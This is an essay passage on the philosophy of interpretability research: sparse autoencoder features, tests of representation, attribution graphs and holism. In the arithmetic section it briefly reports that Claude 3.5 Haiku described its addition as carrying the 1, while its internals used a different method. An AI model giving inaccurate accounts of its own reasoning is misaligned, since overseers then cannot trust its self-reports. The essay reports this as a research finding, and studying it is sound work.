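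Splitting doesn't show that any of these features is spurious. "French text" and "French text with a date" can both be regularities of the data and of the activations. But the network is the same whether a researcher gives the SAE room for 16,000 features or a million. A dictionary therefore cannot be read as a list of the network's computational units without some independent reason to prefer its size. (Whether a single correct list should exist at all is a separate question.)

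### When are the features unique?

Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the right features only if they know what those features are, so some test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although their explained variance was about 0.67.

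In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four types of SAE then reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore describe activations fairly well using directions that were not used to produce them.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching strengths. For example, if a dictionary contains both unit directions of the invented layer and two slanted directions in the same plane, the SAE can reconstruct any activations exactly with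 either pair, so two SAEs with this dictionary could use different features for the same text.

Their main theorem gives conditions that rule this out. The reconstruction error must be small, and the features active on any two inputs must, taken together, be nearly at right angles to one another. Features must also occur in enough different combinations, so that no two are always active together, and their strengths must vary enough. The differences between the two SAEs shrink towards zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

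They also changed the SAE itself to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative strengths, so that the dictionary did not need separate features for opposite directions. They penalised features that were active together but whose directions were far from perpendicular, and they replaced the simple encoder with one that works in several steps. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another to a TopK SAE. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched features in two runs, and overlap is the number of features active in both runs as a proportion of those active in either.

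| SAE | Similarity, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the added penalty | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the multi-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full set of changes made the features almost unique. On the activations of a real language model, the same version had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Allowing negative strengths increased agreement most, but the runs still shared only 63% of their active features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but also mention that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations properly. The theorem may not help much while the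 error is this large. It describes what unique features would require, but does not yet establish that current SAEs find them in a language model.

Even if the features were unique, they might not be the true ones. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" and say that their conditions do not guarantee that an SAE recovers the concepts that produced the data. The conditions also do not guarantee that the network uses the features. An SAE could find the same features every time in activity that no later layer uses, since its loss would be the same whether or not a later layer used that activity. To find out whether a feature is a unit of the computation, researchers have to intervene on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that knowing how a feature's activity varies with a behaviour is not in general enough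 to tell how changing the feature would affect that behaviour, or even whether the effect would be positive or negative.

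## Do features found this way explain what the network does?

Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will change its output. Intervening on a feature is therefore informative only if we know beforehand what result to expect. What we expect depends on what we think the feature does, which is usually to represent something, such as the language a text is written in. Philosophers have long debated what it takes for part of a brain to represent something, and several have applied their answers to neural networks.

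### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), Iwan Williams borrows two terms from that debate to separate the two meanings of "feature". The *vehicle* is the thing inside the network that represents something, such as a direction in activation space. The *content* is what it represents, such as a dog's head or the colour red. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy things is a question about content, and which layer detects curves is a question about vehicles.

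An SAE finds possible vehicles of representation, and the labels are hypotheses about what those vehicles represent. Only the vehicles take part in the network's arithmetic, so the arithmetic would be the same under any label. We can therefore reasonably ask what a claim about content adds to an explanation.

Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that whether a system represents things correctly explains why it succeeds or fails. Suppose a language model continues a French text in French. Its weights and activations explain why it produced those words. If a direction in its activations represents French, and later layers use that direction to choose the language of the next word, we can also explain why the words were appropriate. If the model represented a Catalan text as French and continued it in French, the same representation would explain the mistake.

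Shea adds that in some cases, such as brain lesions, the properties of the vehicle, not its content, explain the behaviour. Removing a feature from a network is much like a lesion. If the output gets worse, the vehicle matters, but the feature's label may still be wrong.

Frances Egan objects that content is not strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science, and that even in Shea's account it is only a heuristic. If she is right, the causal account of the vehicles already explains the behaviour, and labels just help people follow it. Her view is close to the causal requirement, and Shea's is closer to the contribution requirement. But the disagreement makes little difference to how researchers should test a label, because a label that predicts the wrong effects is also a bad heuristic.

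### Three conditions for a representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns ideas that many philosophers share into tests for language models. In one example, an older language model called BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT processed "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT's activations to represent the word as a verb.

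Harding proposes three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

A researcher can test whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is there. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this does not show that the network represents the property. If you threw block letters into a pond, someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. The label scores of SAE features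 are limited evidence for the same reason.

To test whether the network uses the information, Harding would remove it and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so she requires the intervention to increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for them. A probe's uncertainty (entropy) is 0.08 bits when it is 99% sure that a noun is singular, and rises to 1 bit when it is only 50% sure. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Otherwise, an attempt to remove information about whether a noun is singular might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, and the researcher would attribute the worse output to the wrong property.

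The output must also get worse in the way the explanation predicts. Suppose a model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention makes the two equally likely, this is evidence that the model was using information about grammatical number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

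To test the third condition, Harding would correct the supposed error by changing BERT's activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. BERT should then rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

Editing a representation can also provide evidence when the model has made no mistake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes such a test on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, but the model might not have used this information. When researchers edited the activations to change the board state they represented, the model's output changed as expected.

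Some philosophers reject Harding's third condition. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. Yetman also objects that tying the definition to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein find the condition redundant for deciding when a model's internal states count as beliefs. But even if the condition does not belong in the definition, testing for it is useful for finding out why a model fails.

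Carrying information may also be only one way to have content. Williams and colleagues mention theories on which a vehicle represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. The circles in the modular addition networks are a natural example, because moving around the circle corresponds to adding.

### Removing a feature

Researchers usually intervene on an SAE feature by removing or amplifying it. If the activations are x and the feature has strength z and direction d, removal (ablation) changes x to x − zd. Amplification, often called steering, changes x to x + sd, where the researcher chooses s. A large s can push the activations to values that no real text would produce, and those abnormal values may be the cause of a strange output.

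Removing a feature can also mislead. In the invented two-unit layer for French texts and dates, removing the diagonal feature changes the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the next word is no longer in French and the model no longer continues the date. Someone who had labelled the feature "French text with a date" would take this as confirmation of the label. But switching off the first unit alone changes the language and leaves the date intact, so the network has two vehicles here. Harding's control for other properties would have revealed the mistake, because removing the diagonal feature erases information about both French and dates.

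It helps to predict the effect before making the change. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive predictions from the weights alone. They distinguish what a feature reads through its encoder from what it writes through its decoder. To find what it writes, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. For example, one feature in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B raises the scores of "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another raises the scores of words for "your" in several languages.

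Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens resemble each other, both in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this standard, though the exact share depends on the cut-offs they chose. They then removed 100 semantic features per layer from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they paired each one with a non-semantic feature of the same size that was active at the same position, and removed that too. The semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of its top token in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

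A feature can respond to a recognisable input without having a recognisable effect on the output. In Llama's early layers, many features clearly recognise particular input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half of features do.

Other features affect which positions the model takes information from. An attention head compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly influence the queries or keys of particular heads in the next layer. Removing one of the query features typically changed the attention in that head at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. For the key features, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37.

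A label based on the texts that activate such a feature would not mention this role. "Directs attention to an earlier word" does not describe a text's subject, but a person can understand it, so the feature could satisfy the contribution requirement without the vocabulary requirement. However, the experiment shows only that the head's attention changes, not how this helps the model predict the text. Liu and Deng also tested each feature on its strongest example, where its effect was likely to be unusually large.

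### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers often choose which feature to change by looking for one whose activity correlates with the behaviour they want to affect. Guo and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose two units always have the same value, and later layers use only the second. The first unit predicts the output perfectly, and a line fitted to the data predicts that the output will rise by 1 when the first unit does. But if only the first unit is raised, the output doesn't change. Collecting more text would not reveal the problem, because the two units match on every text.

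Guo and colleagues give an example from a real model, Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked the model's features by importance. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, although it altered the activations four times as much as removing the feature ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

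The better evidence comes from tests of four language models on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting numbers. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting what a change to a feature would do. One was a probe that related the feature's activity to the model's confidence in the right answer. The other was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the activations. Researchers can calculate the gradient directly because they know all the weights.

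For features chosen by the statistical method, the gradient typically predicted an effect only 3% to 5% as large as the probe did. When the researchers slightly amplified or weakened features, the results closely matched the gradient's predictions. When removing a single feature changed confidence, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

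The probe scored badly partly because it read only the last position in the prompt, where many features are never active. It predicted no effect for those features, which counted as a wrong answer. The gradient is also limited, because it describes only small changes. When the researchers raised features to five times the largest activation they had observed, the gradient's predictions were badly wrong for most of them.

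Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They scored each feature on how well it captures patterns in the input and on how clearly it affects the output, and found that few features score highly on both. In Harding's terms, the first score concerns information and the second concerns use.

### From Dallas to Austin

Knowing that a feature strongly affects the output doesn't fully explain its role unless we also know what activates it and which later features it acts through. Researchers have therefore begun to trace whole circuits of features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender always went together, so it relied partly on gender. They removed the features in its circuit that seemed unrelated to profession, and the classifier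 then did much better on data where gender did not predict profession. Since people chose the features by what they appeared to represent, this is some evidence that those judgements were right.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to a question that requires two steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their features came from a transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output that a layer's hidden units compute, and not the activations it receives. They then drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature contributed to others and to the output on a single prompt. They left out weak links and grouped features with similar roles by hand. The simplified graph has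 three main steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate a group of features related to Texas.
2. Meanwhile, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas group and the capital-naming group together raise the probability of "Austin", partly by activating features for saying "Austin".

The Dallas features also linked directly to the features for saying "Austin", so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a shortcut.

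The researchers tested this account by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but left the capital-naming group largely unaffected. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming group and hardly changed the Texas features. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". Features for places that are not American states, such as China, could also change the answer to the matching capital, but they had to be activated more strongly.

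This is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy. If the Texas features represent the state, replacing them with California features should make the model answer as though Dallas were in California, and it did. Random damage might well have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but it would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. The experiment makes the model misrepresent where Dallas is and shows that this leads to the corresponding mistake. The separate effects of suppressing "Dallas" and "capital" are also a partial control of the kind Harding wants. However, the evidence is about groups of features that people put together, so it does not show that each feature in a group is a separate unit of the computation.

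Much of the model's behaviour is still unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a transcoder replaced a model's hidden units, the resulting model gave the same output as the original only about half the time. To match the original on a particular prompt, an attribution graph therefore includes error terms for activity that no feature captures. These graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show that a head moved information about Texas to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to the right word. Features like those that Liu and Deng found to steer attention would be important for explaining this.

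Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas example shows that features can explain some of the model's behaviour, but not that they can explain most of it.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In several comparisons in 2025, SAE features were disappointing tools for detecting and controlling what a network represents. We might expect them to do better if they were the network's own units. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues tested a range of methods on Gemma 2 models. Comparing the average activations for texts with and without a concept detected the concept better than using an SAE feature. The best way to steer the model towards a concept was to ask for it in the prompt.

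Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets. They included conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as when examples were few or mislabelled. Probes that used SAE features sometimes did best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts with harmful intent. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse on those prompts. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

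Poor feature selection can explain why SAE features did badly at steering in *AxBench*, but not why they were also worse at detecting concepts. *AxBench* selected features by their labels, which describe the texts that activate them. When Arad and colleagues left out features that had little clear effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well, which made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Guo and colleagues also got better results by choosing features for their effect. In every model and task they compared, removing the sets of features they chose by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than removing sets chosen by correlation.

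Another reply is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers do not know what to look for. To train an ordinary probe for harmful intent, researchers have to think of harmful intent first and collect examples, whereas an SAE can suggest properties that nobody had thought to test.

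Both replies are reasonable, and usefulness is different from explanation, since a prompt can steer a model very well without revealing anything about how the model works. But the comparisons have some bearing on explanation. If a model had a single part for harmful intent, and the SAE had found it, a probe that used this feature should also work on unfamiliar prompts. The poor results suggest that the SAE divided the relevant information among many features or lost some of it. An ordinary probe that does better has found more of the information but, like the equipment at the pond, does not show that the network uses it.

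### When a feature has earned its place

A feature can have both a good label and a large effect and still not belong in an explanation. The diagonal feature in the invented layer has both, although the network never uses it as a unit. A better standard is that the label should predict how the output will change when we alter the feature, and this change should be one we would not expect if the feature represented something else or if altering it merely damaged the network. The change should not affect unrelated properties, and it should be larger than the effect of a comparable change to another feature. We should also be able to say how the feature's effect contributes to the behaviour we want to explain.

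By this standard, the group of Texas features helps explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Its content predicts the mistakes the model makes when researchers replace it, and the graph shows how it combines with the request for a capital. Liu and Deng's attention features have passed a demanding causal test, but we won't know how they help explain any particular behaviour until someone finds out what the model does with the information they help to move. We know less about the 23rd-ranked feature in the Turkish example. Removing it makes the right answer more likely, but we don't know what it represents or why it made that answer less likely.

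Few of these experiments begin with a mistake that the model made on its own. Building on Harding's example of the waltzes, researchers could look for wrong answers where a feature is active but, judging by its label, should not be. They could then switch the feature off and check whether the answer improves. If it did, the feature would help to explain a failure as well as a success, as Shea expects of a real representation.

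## Can parts explain if their roles change with context?

In the exclusive-or network, switching on one input can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input. Some philosophers think the parts of every complex system depend on each other in this way, and that none has a function of its own. If so, no parts of a language model explain its behaviour, and better tools will not help researchers find any.

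### The holist argument

Holists think that we can explain a complex system's behaviour only by properties of the whole. Chemero and Silberstein argue this for the brain, and Rathkopf argues it for large systems of interacting components in general. In *Getting over Atomism*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston reconstructs their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To decompose a system, we must assign a function to each part.
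2. We can do this only if what a part does can be described with little reference to the rest of the system.
3. In a complex system, what a part does depends on events outside it, on the timing of its interactions and on the layout of the whole network.
4. So we cannot decompose a complex system or explain it by a mechanism.

Holists accept that brains have cells and that some simple systems can be decomposed. For complex behaviour, they recommend explanations that don't mention the function of any part. In one of Rathkopf's examples, the speed at which a disease spreads depends on two properties of the whole network of people: the average number of steps between two people and how often a person's contacts also know each other.

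Burnston accepts the third premise and rejects the second, which is central to a view he calls atomism. He sees the appeal of atomism, because if every part had one fixed function, researchers could study the parts separately and then explain any behaviour by recombining them. But systems may not be built that way, and decomposition doesn't require them to be. The cosines in the modular addition networks are some evidence of this, since they make sense only in combination.

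### Functions that hold within a context

Burnston's alternative, which he calls contextualism, requires a decomposition to let us say what function a part performs within a given context. It also requires parts to differ from one another in how their functions vary across contexts.

Burnston's main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. Later experiments showed that its cells also respond to depth. Their activity predicts an animal's judgements of depth, and stimulating them can change those judgements. Since 94% of the cells respond to both motion and depth, researchers cannot divide the area into a motion part and a depth part. He also doubts that any single description could cover both functions and still distinguish MT from other visual areas.

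Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, describes an experiment by Cohen and Newsome. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported the main direction of movement, choosing between up and down in one task and between left and right in the other. An MT cell that prefers movement up and to the left and another that prefers movement up and to the right would cooperate in the first task, because activity in either is evidence for "up". In the second task they would compete, because their activity is evidence for opposite answers.

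Cohen and Newsome reasoned that cells working together should share more of their random variation from trial to trial. Pairs like this one did vary together more in the up-or-down task than in the left-or-right task, although the monkeys saw the same kind of dots in both.

An atomist could reply that each cell always has the same function, detecting movement in its preferred direction, and that the rest of the brain uses the result in two ways. That may be right about what the cell responds to. But we can't tell how a cell helps the monkey choose just from knowing that it detects movement up and to the left. We also need to know which choice the monkey faces, so the role that matters for the contribution requirement depends on context.

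The experiment does not show what regroups the cells. Cohen and Newsome suggested signals from areas nearer the front of the brain, but they had measured only correlations. This is not enough to support Burnston's claim that researchers can find the mechanisms that recognise a context and reorganise the system to suit it.

He has better evidence from a study of mice by Wu and colleagues (2020). A mouse had to remember one stimulus, wait, and compare it with a second, licking to the left if they matched and to the right if they did not. Disabling a motor area during the wait impaired the mice, and the longer it was disabled, the worse they did. This should have done no harm if frontal areas made the comparison and the motor area only carried out the decision. Disabling the frontal areas affected performance only while the first stimulus was present. The motor area itself therefore seems to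 take into account the context, which here is the first stimulus.

The exclusive-or network has a simple mechanism of this kind. When the second input is already on, the hidden unit h₂ reverses the effect of switching on the first input. The decomposition explains why the first input's effect depends on context, even though such dependence was supposed to make decomposition impossible.

### When does a role become empty?

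Contextualism would be too easy to satisfy if researchers could invent a new context whenever a part did something unexpected. In the extreme case, every input would be its own context, and the "functions" would be a list of what each part did on each input.

Freeborn describes how a network of ReLU units divides the space of possible inputs into regions, with the output following a linear formula within each one. A list of these regions and formulas would show how each input's role changes with context. For inputs between 0 and 1, the exclusive-or network has two regions. The output is x₁ + x₂ where the inputs add up to 1 or less, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ where they add up to more, so each input has a fixed effect within each region. Two regions are easy to understand, but a large network can have far too many to list. The formula for one region may be little help in understanding the next, and a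 complete list would explain hardly more than a table of inputs and outputs.

If roles may vary, the contribution requirement must therefore also require that a role hold across a range of cases, including some the researcher has not yet examined. Burnston makes a similar point in response to the worry that contextualism leaves only "a hodgepodge of single cases". Researchers have to find out which changes of context alter a part's function. For example, MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so this function covers many situations and supports predictions about new ones. It also helps to find the mechanism that switches between roles. Otherwise, attributing a surprising result to a change of context may only relabel a failed prediction.

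Silberstein objects that mechanists who make all these concessions have given up what distinguished them from holists, and that the remaining dispute is about words. Burnston replies that the two sides still give researchers different advice, because mechanists should keep looking for what the lower-level parts do even after someone has described the pattern of the whole.

Burnston illustrates this with Plinko, a television game in which a ball falls through rows of obstacles into one of several prize boxes. Suppose a lever and some gears can rearrange the obstacles into corridors and clearings, with a few clearings connected to many others. The new layout affects how quickly a ball crosses the board, but the gears explain the layout, and the collisions explain each ball's path. The example shows that parts can explain behaviour even when it depends on their layout. It does not establish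 that brains work this way, and Burnston acknowledges that the parts of a brain often influence each other in both directions.

Another objection, from Hüttemann and Love, is that the search for whatever sets the context might never end. If a part's function depends on a second part, whose function depends on a third, the explanation may have to keep growing. Burnston accepts that some systems could be so interconnected that nobody can separate a mechanism from its surroundings. In a language model the search does end, because everything the model does with a prompt depends on the prompt and the fixed weights, but the explanation may have to include much of the network.

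Some changes of role disappear when researchers find a better description. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, seemed at first to represent whether each square held a black or a white disc in a way that only nonlinear probes could read. Freeborn reports Neel Nanda's later finding that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A direction that indicates a black disc on one turn therefore indicates a white disc on the next. If researchers label that direction "mine" instead of "black", its role stays the same throughout the game, and a linear probe can read the board.

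### How language models add numbers

The small networks trained on modular addition learned one method that worked for every pair of numbers, but language models, which learn arithmetic from text, use many partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced the arithmetic of several language models to individual hidden units. Many of these units follow a rough rule, becoming active when the numbers fit a certain pattern and raising the scores of answers that go with it. The researchers concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following a general algorithm.

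One of these units raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05" more than those of any other numbers, and the researchers classified it partly as a rule for results from 4 to 6. The numbers whose scores it raises most after those include 948 and 891, so the label does not describe everything the unit does.

An invented example shows how rough rules can give an exact answer. Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59, and three of its rules are active. Each adds one point to the answers it favours:

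| Answer | Between 80 and 99 | Between 92 and 110 | Ends in 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **95** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 95 gets three points. If we remove the second rule, 85 and 95 tie. But if the model also had a rule for answers between 90 and 99, removing the second rule would not change the result. In both cases the second rule adds a point to every answer between 92 and 110, but the *effect of removing it* depends on which other rules are present. A holist might say that the rule's role therefore depends on the other rules. But treating what the rule does as the same as the effect of removing it makes the holists' third premise seem more damaging than it is.

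Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split when they used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, using features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The two results combine to give 95.

Children usually learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. Neither path does this. The rough estimate replaces the carry, even if it is off by a few units, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate were nearer to 85 than to 95, the two paths would together give 85. If this account is right, some of the model's wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, which the researchers could check.

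Both paths satisfy the contribution requirement, because anyone who can add can follow them. They also satisfy the vocabulary requirement, since "about 92" and "ends in 5" are ordinary descriptions of numbers. But a person asked how to add would not list these steps. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, the explanation it generated was the school method of carrying the 1. A researcher who had started from that method would have looked for a part that carries, which the model did not use.

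The features for last digits also keep their role when the task changes. Lindsey and colleagues found them active in texts that contain no written sum, such as journal references, where the model can predict the publication year from the volume number. Completing a reference does not look like arithmetic, but the features still do the same addition.

A bag of heuristics is harder to explain as a whole than these two paths are. Even if we can read each rule, we still need to know why so many imperfect rules together usually produce the right answer, and an explanation of one sum may not carry over to another. Freeborn takes the heuristics as evidence of partial understanding, because they capture real patterns in arithmetic, though these patterns do not extend to all numbers. He also notes that Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers small enough for each model to represent as a single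 token.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may lack neat parts even when its task has a neat solution. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program made new ones by varying the networks that generated them. The researchers trained the others conventionally to reproduce that picture.

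Each network takes a point's position and returns its colour. The researchers could therefore show any hidden unit's activity across all the points as a picture. In the bred network, many of these pictures were orderly, and changing certain weights altered one recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth was open. In the conventionally trained networks, the pictures were much more disorderly, and changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways that made little sense.

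Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network splits what could be one piece of information into separate, redundant pieces (*fractured*), and those pieces influence behaviours that ought to be independent (*entangled*). For instance, a network might draw the two sides of a symmetrical face separately, with no part representing the symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a gap between observation and intervention, since two representations can give the same outputs but respond differently when changed.

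The comparison is a reason not to infer a network's parts from its task. Both networks draw an equally symmetrical skull, but "draw one side and mirror it" could be a true account of only one of them. A correct decomposition of a fractured network may have to assign roles that hold in only one area of the picture. It could still explain how the network draws the skull, but it would be longer, and we would learn less from it about what happens when a weight changes.

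It is uncertain how far this extends to larger models. Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis about deep learning in general, but a structure useful for drawing other images does not help a network that has to reproduce only one. Conventional training also produced the modular addition networks, so it does not always lead to fracture.

Freeborn's own "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that networks often capture real regularities, but as a patchwork of solutions that each work locally. He borrows a distinction from Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it joins independent claims, so that evidence for one doesn't support the others. Freeborn applies this to the modular addition network, whose correct answers were largely independent of one another before its accuracy jumped but all came from one method afterwards.

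He also trained networks to predict the position of Mars in the sky from the date, using Tycho Brahe's observations. One version fitted curves to the recorded positions. It reproduced the periodic pattern of the planet's apparent movement but contained nothing that corresponded to an orbit. Another was restricted to elliptical orbits and produced an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Its parts have clear astronomical meanings, but only because Freeborn built the ellipse into the design. Without such constraints, he argues, patchwork solutions are often easier to reach and maintain through training.

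If he is right, researchers should be careful about assuming that a part has the same role in different contexts. In a unified network, a test on some inputs is evidence about the rest because the same method handles them all. But in a patchwork, a part may match its label on every prompt tested and still do something else on others.

### Does only the whole network represent anything?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, raises a more general doubt about assigning meanings to parts by asking whether the parts of a network correspond to parts of what it models. One of his examples is a network that predicts how much energy is released or absorbed when a material forms. Its makers reported that the first layer groups the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers reflect interactions between elements. Duede thinks such observations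 do not justify believing that the layers contain chemical knowledge.

Duede considers the common claim that networks have distributed representations, in which each unit helps to represent many things. On a strong reading, every weight takes part in representing everything, so "only the entire function" represents any particular content. He argues that we would then have no reason to expect individual units to have definite meanings. Changing one weight or retraining the network would alter what every unit contributes.

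He concludes, more modestly than the strong reading, that the evidence supports treating a deep network as a highly idealised model, like a simulation that represents a fluid by a grid of points. The simulation can predict the flow even though the fluid contains no grid. He also allows that patterns of activity inside a network can be representations in another sense, if they have identifiable effects on its behaviour. Explaining the network's behaviour requires representations of this second kind.

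The strong reading does not rule out decomposition. Even if every weight has some influence on every output, some influences can be much larger than others. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "capital", the features for Texas hardly changed, which would be surprising if everything the network represents depended equally on everything else. Duede compares distribution to the Fourier transform, where changing a function at one point can change all its frequency components. But Nanda and colleagues used the same transform to find a few frequencies in activity spread over many units, so whether something is distributed can depend on which parts we choose.

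### Are features the parts of meaning?

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers a different kind of holism, about meaning. A language model represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings tend to be close together. Grindrod takes this to suggest that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. SAE features seem to offer an alternative, in which the meaning of "king" combines simpler meanings such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

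An SAE rebuilds the model's activations by adding features together, but this does not show that this alternative is right. Grindrod argues by analogy that we can rebuild something from pieces that are not meaningful parts of it. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be identical, and we could use them to rebuild many different words, but they would not be parts of the words' meanings.

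SAE features are often easier to interpret than strips of paper, so Grindrod also looks at what they respond to. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator finds himself "growing grim", only four features contributed noticeably to the word "growing". One responds to forms of "grow", another to the ending "-ing", a third to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and a fourth to verbs connected with the body. The "grow" feature was at 45% of its maximum and the others were between 8% and 15%. Together, the features describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but nearly all of its core meaning comes from the "grow" feature, which is hardly simpler than the word itself.

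Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. Features in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific, so they are usually further from basic meanings. Some dictionaries have tens of millions of features, far more than there are words. He concludes that the existence of features does not refute holism about meaning. Features can belong to the same network of similarities as words without being more basic than them.

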